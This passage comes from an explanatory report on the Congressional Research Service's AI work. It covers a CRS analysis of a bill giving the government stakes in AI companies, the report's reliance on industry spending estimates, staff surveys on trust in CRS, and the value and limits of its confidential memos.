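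CRS compared the bill with existing deals, including the government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel and the "golden share" that gives it a say in decisions at U.S. Steel. It warned that companies might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. It also described earlier investment booms, such as the British railway mania of the 1840s, that ended in crashes.

Much of the evidence came from businesses with an interest in the subject. CRS gave two estimates of worldwide spending on AI over the next several years, about $7.5 trillion from "one investment manager" and about $7.6 trillion from "another investment firm". The links lead to PIMCO and Goldman Sachs, but an aide reading a printed copy wouldn't see those names.

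The report deals almost entirely with money. CRS did not consider that a government with half the votes at an AI company might also be able to stop the company from training or releasing a dangerous model, or push it to move faster in a race with China. Both possibilities bear directly on the debate over frontier AI.

### How much staff rely on CRS

Surveys show that staff value nonpartisan information but provide little evidence on how much staff use CRS's work on AI. In a poll reported in The Social Media Monthly's *Congressional Staff Love To Tweet, But Wary Of Social Media*, 88% of staffers trusted CRS as a source of policy information, almost as many as trusted GAO (90%). About 80% trusted trade associations, so staff seem to trust most of their usual sources. Aides may trust CRS but not have time to read its reports.

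Roll Call's *Congress Is Broken and Staff Members Know Why* (2017) describes a survey of 184 senior staffers by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works. The staffers complained, among other things, of poor access to nonpartisan reports. Brookings' *Congress Has a Capacity Problem* connects similar dissatisfaction with cuts to CRS, but notes that senior aides were considerably less happy with Congress's technology. These complaints suggest that staff want more of what CRS provides, but not necessarily that CRS does its work badly.

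The Congressional Management Foundation's later survey, *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), ran from August to November 2023. It invited more than 2,700 senior staffers and got 138 responses, or about 5%. The respondents may have been unusually frustrated or unusually interested in reform, so even a precise question about CRS would have given only a rough answer.

Foreign legislatures also read CRS's work. Peru's Congress translated the short, plain report on agents as *Inteligencia artificial agéntica y ciberataques* (2026).

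The confidential memos could be more important than anything CRS publishes, because an analyst can answer a member's exact question and discuss a bill before it is introduced. Confidentiality also lets members ask basic questions without embarrassment, which is valuable when senators like Durbin admit that their committees lack expertise. But outside experts can't correct a memo they never see, as they could the sentence about Claude's code in a public report.
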